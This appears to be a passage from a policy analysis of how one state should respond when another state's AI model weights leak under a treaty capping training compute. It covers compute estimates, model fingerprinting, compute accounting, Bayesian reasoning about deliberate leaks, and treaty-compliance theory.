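B can count the weights in the files but not the training tokens, and the usual estimate of training compute needs both numbers. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks that larger models do worse, shows how much outsiders depend on what developers disclose. To estimate the tokens behind OpenAI's GPT-2, the researchers took the published size of its training text, 40 gigabytes, and assumed the same ratio as for GPT-3, whose 570 gigabytes held 400 billion tokens:

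40 × (400 billion ÷ 570) ≈ 28 billion tokens

A company that has hidden a model from inspectors will not have published the number of tokens it used for training. The weights hold some traces of the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), researchers used published weights to pick substitute fine-tuning data from a large body of text, and a model trained on the substitute came close to the original's performance. But they could not say how much of the real data anyone could recover, and a good substitute does not show how many tokens the developer used.

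B can also work backwards from the limit. If the model uses all trillion weights for every token, a lawful run could have included at most:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² tokens

That is fewer than two tokens per weight. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on about 21.5 tokens per weight, and at that ratio the leaked model would have taken:

6 × 10¹² × (2.15 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 13 times the limit. A company could have trained a giant model on very little text, but the result would probably be poor for its size, and B can test that. Large size and high scores together are strong evidence of a large training run, but not proof.

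The inference fails for a model that uses only some of its weights at a time, because compute estimates, such as those in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), count only active weights. If the leaked model used 50 billion weights per token, its developer could have trained it on 33 trillion tokens without exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. B would also miss heavy post-training, which adds computation without adding weights.

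The date matters even more, because a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP was lawful in December and forbidden in January. Weights carry no reliable date. If the model can describe events from March, someone trained it after those events, but that could have been a stranger who fine-tuned the leaked copy. A model that can't describe anything after December could still have been trained in June on old text. A's list would help more if it included a digital fingerprint of each file. An exact match would show that the files existed before the treaty, but a mismatch would show little, since someone could have altered the leaked copy.

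*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a method that B could use to trace an altered model. The method multiplies the matrices that carry data into and out of each part of a model, subtracts a pattern that independently trained models share, and compares what is left between two models. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. In tests on small models, the score separated altered copies from independently trained models without error. It also distinguished three public descendants of Llama 2 from seven models that only shared its design, and it still identified copies whose weights had been reordered to disguise them.

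However, the method compares only models with the same number of layers and the same internal width, so B would need another model from A's company with matching dimensions. It cannot show which of two related models came first, and it treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher. It also needs independent models of the same design to compare against. With seven of them, it guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. Even a perfect match would identify the company that trained the model but not the person who copied the files.

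A could prove much more than B can, if its company kept the right records. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a way for a trainer to certify a run by recording quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and replaying parts of the training when a checker asks. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion weights, one five-hundredth the size of the model in this case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could trace the training back to the random starting weights and add up all the FLOP. Neither method can supply records for a model that a company trained without it.

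Inspectors would then have to look at the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors check the log by rerunning some of the work, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. The secret run would have taken 20,000 Nvidia H100s about 76 days at the speed assumed in the previous section, which would leave a large gap in the log unless the company had spread the work over many sites. Most of the technology for such checks needs years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access and interviews with staff can often make up for the missing technology, so B would learn most from the access A gave it.

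### What B should infer from A's response

Even if inspectors confirm that the leaked model is the old one, B still wants to know whether A's government arranged the leak, perhaps to arm an ally, or failed to prevent it. Putnam had this doubt in mind when he wrote about involuntary defection. The following numbers are invented to illustrate B's reasoning. B starts with a 10% belief that the leak was deliberate. It thinks A would stay silent 60% of the time after a deliberate leak and 10% of the time after an accident. It thinks A would give prompt notice and open its laboratories to inspection 5% of the time after a deliberate leak and 60% of the time after an accident.

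Imagine 1,000 such leaks, of which 100 are deliberate and 900 accidental. A stays silent after 60 of the deliberate ones and 90 of the accidental ones, so if B meets silence, the chance that the leak was deliberate is:

60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40%

A opens its laboratories after 5 of the deliberate leaks and 540 of the accidental ones:

5 ÷ (5 + 540) ≈ 0.9%

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the remaining cases, 35 deliberate leaks and 270 accidents, A does something in between, such as giving late notice or a partial account. B would then put the chance that the leak was deliberate at about 11%, almost the same as before, so a half-hearted explanation would hardly reassure B.

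The answer depends heavily on how much B distrusted A beforehand.

| B's belief before the leak | After silence | After notice and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 86% | 8% |
| 90% | 98% | 43% |

A government that initially put the chance of a deliberate leak at 90% would still be more suspicious after a full inspection than one that initially put it at 10% would be after silence. Suppose B would suspend the treaty whenever it thought a deliberate leak more likely than not. Silence would then lead B to suspend the treaty if its initial estimate was above about 14%.

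B could also be wrong about how A behaves. Pakistan's secrecy over Khan would have made sense whether or not the army was involved. If innocent governments stay silent 40% of the time to protect their laboratories, silence raises B's suspicion only from 10% to 14%. B might also suspect that a guilty A would stage an inspection. If that happened after 30% of deliberate leaks, openness would lower B's suspicion to about 5% rather than 1%.

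A treaty can change these numbers by giving innocent states a strong reason to answer. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. If only 2% of innocent states still kept quiet under such rules, silence would raise B's belief from 10% to 77%.

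If the leaked model came from a secret training run, A would be unlikely to expose its own cheating by leaking it, so B should start with a lower estimate of the chance that the leak was deliberate. A would have a motive to stay silent whoever leaked the files, so B should treat silence mainly as evidence that A's government knew about the run. The leaker may have been an employee who wanted to expose the run, in which case a treaty that required A to punish every leaker would help A hide the breach.

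B would also worry about models that had not leaked. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of AI firms that agree to slow down, assumes that rivals see a firm's new abilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Leaks shorten the delay, so a government that expected its secret models to leak would have less to gain from training them.

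*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how starting distrust affects two rivals developing a technology that may cause a disaster. Each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the rivals may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, an endless race between two rational rivals becomes very unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but suggest that the model may also fit the United States and China. If so, a badly handled leak could do great harm by moving B from high to intermediate trust, where the treaty might survive or collapse.

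They also find that better monitoring can backfire. If each side can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. This applies less to A and B while both are keeping to the limit, but it would matter if the treaty lapsed and they had to negotiate a new one.

### Managing a failure or punishing a cheat

Even if B knew the facts, its officials might disagree about what to do, because scholars disagree about why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, accept that nobody can prove either that states generally keep their promises or that they break them whenever it suits them. They think it more useful to presume that states mean to comply, and they trace most failures to ambiguous treaty wording, limited capacity, and the time large changes take. They treat these causes as defences a state can offer in good faith.

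The old model fits this account well. The treaty has no rule on guarding weights, so A can plead ambiguity. It can also plead limited capacity, because many treaties bind governments but aim to change private behaviour. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, has to control power stations and drivers. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq bought supplies for its nuclear programme from companies in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest. If those governments could not stop physical goods from leaving, A may be telling the truth when it says it could not stop a file from leaking.

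A secret training run is hard to explain as a misunderstanding or an oversight. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is clear, and a government able to enforce it should have noticed 20,000 chips running one job for 76 days.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that good compliance records are misleading because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating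 as the cuts get deeper.

A training limit would be a very deep agreement, since it would stop A's and B's companies from doing what they are spending fortunes to do. Downs and colleagues would expect it to fail without serious penalties. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons, above the cap of 33,000. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew of or suspected. On this view, transparency matters because it leads other states to respond to violations.

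The two sides disagree even about why one successful rule worked. For more than twenty years, states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little effect. In 1978 they began to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right, and they suggest a better rule for model weights. Inspectors can't easily confirm that no file has ever left a laboratory, but they could check that the laboratory has a physical limit on outgoing data, and its government could shut down a laboratory without one.

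Penalties are still more appropriate for the secret training run than for the leak of the old model. To deter cheating, a penalty must be at least as large as A's gain from it, and A may have gained nothing from an accidental leak.

### Who gains when the weights are public

Realists, who see international politics as a contest among states with no authority above them, add another reason for B to worry. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argues that liberal theorists had misunderstood how this lack of authority makes states reluctant to cooperate. A state may reject a bargain that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use the advantage against it. A simple formula for this concern is:

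U = V − k × (W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. If a treaty is worth 4 to B and 6 to A, B values it at 4 when it doesn't care about the gap (k = 0). When k = 3, B values the treaty at −2 and refuses it.

This argument fits leaked weights poorly, because B gets them too. A's company already had the model, so the leak gives A nothing new. If the files are worth 3 to B and k is 1 for both states, the leak is worth 6 to B and −3 to A, because B has caught up without paying for the training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A government with such a lead would need a very strong reason to give it away, which supports B's low initial estimate of the probability that the leak was deliberate. A might even suspect B of stealing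 the files.

The effect of a leak also depends on how many chips each state has. Suppose each copy of the model needs 16 chips, and that A has 1.6 million chips, B has 320,000 and a smaller state, C, has 16,000. They can run 100,000, 20,000 and 1,000 copies respectively. After the leak, B has as good a model as A but can run only a fifth as many copies. If A has most of the chips, a leak harms A less than it first seems to, and a deliberate release becomes more plausible. If B has most of the chips, it may gain more from the leak than A ever gained from the model.

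A may also have used the model privately for months to find and fix flaws in its own software. B's laboratories would then have gained a better model, but its hospitals and banks would be easier targets than A's for criminals with the leaked copy. B's science ministry and cyber defence agency could reasonably disagree about whether the leak helped B.

States outside the treaty, such as C, may gain the most. C could never have afforded the original run, and it is free to train the leaked model beyond the limit. If C is A's ally, B has reason to suspect that A leaked the model on purpose. If C is nobody's ally, it has gained on both A and B, and B would probably do better to work with A on containing the damage than to punish A. B therefore has to consider which other states would benefit if it weakened A, which it could ignore if A were its only rival.

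### B's choices

B could accept the leak, demand repair, match what A has done, suspend the treaty or withdraw. Its belief about A does not settle the choice by itself, because mistakes in each direction have different costs. Let W be the cost of suspending a treaty with an honest partner and C the cost of staying in one with a cheat. B should suspend if its belief that A is cheating exceeds:

W ÷ (W + C)

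If staying with a cheat and wrongly suspending are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and B should stay if it got no answer and puts the chance of cheating at 40%. If staying with a cheat is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%, and B should suspend at the same 40% estimate.

B can reasonably **accept** the leak if the model is old and A has explained the loss. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which police enforce loosely without wanting everyone to ignore them. But A may be testing how much B will tolerate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built radars up to 400 kilometres inside its border. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the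 nearest border.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is also the best precedent for **demanding repair**. Unlike most alleged Soviet violations, it was widely regarded as deliberate. The United States raised it for years and linked progress on future arms control to a solution, but never seriously tried to leave the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Chayes and Chayes think the United States could be patient because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence.

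A cannot dismantle a leaked model in the same way. B could still ask A to secure its other laboratories, remove copies from its own websites and let inspectors check its chip logs. After a secret training run, B should also ask what other models the company trained and what happened to the chips. Waiting is riskier here, because a few large training runs could upset the balance the treaty was meant to preserve.

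**Matching** makes little sense after the old model leaks, since B can download it for free. After a secret training run, B might want to train a model of the same size so that A's engineers are not the only ones with the experience. B's generals would consider this proportionate, but A could respond with another run.

**Suspension** requires grounds in the treaty or general law. A three-month suspension would give B enough time for a 76-day training run, even though suspension looks milder because B can end it. A would have to assume that B was training above the limit unless B promised not to do so while it waited for A's answer.

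Finke examines the choice to withdraw most closely. Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have agreed to cap training compute and cannot switch off each other's data centres. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends letting a member leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the newcomer was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 earlier agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three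 months, the START nuclear treaty required six, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

A leak could put C in the newcomer's position within hours of the files appearing online. C would still need chips to run many copies or train the model further, so construction times would still matter, but B would have lost most of the warning that Finke's figure depends on. If A is cheating, it could also finish another 76-day run in four months, while B is still bound by the limit.

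With a shorter period, B's officials might give notice in the first week, before inspectors had seen A's logs, and leave over an accident. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because past withdrawals have caused so much dispute. Without a clause, B would find it hard to leave lawfully. The general rule on changed circumstances, which Finke quotes from the Vienna Convention, applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who remember LLaMA could hardly claim that a leak was unforeseen.

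The notice period also gives A time to change B's mind. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed its decision before the period ended, although it withdrew ten years later. B could similarly give its four months' notice and offer to cancel it if A let inspectors in.
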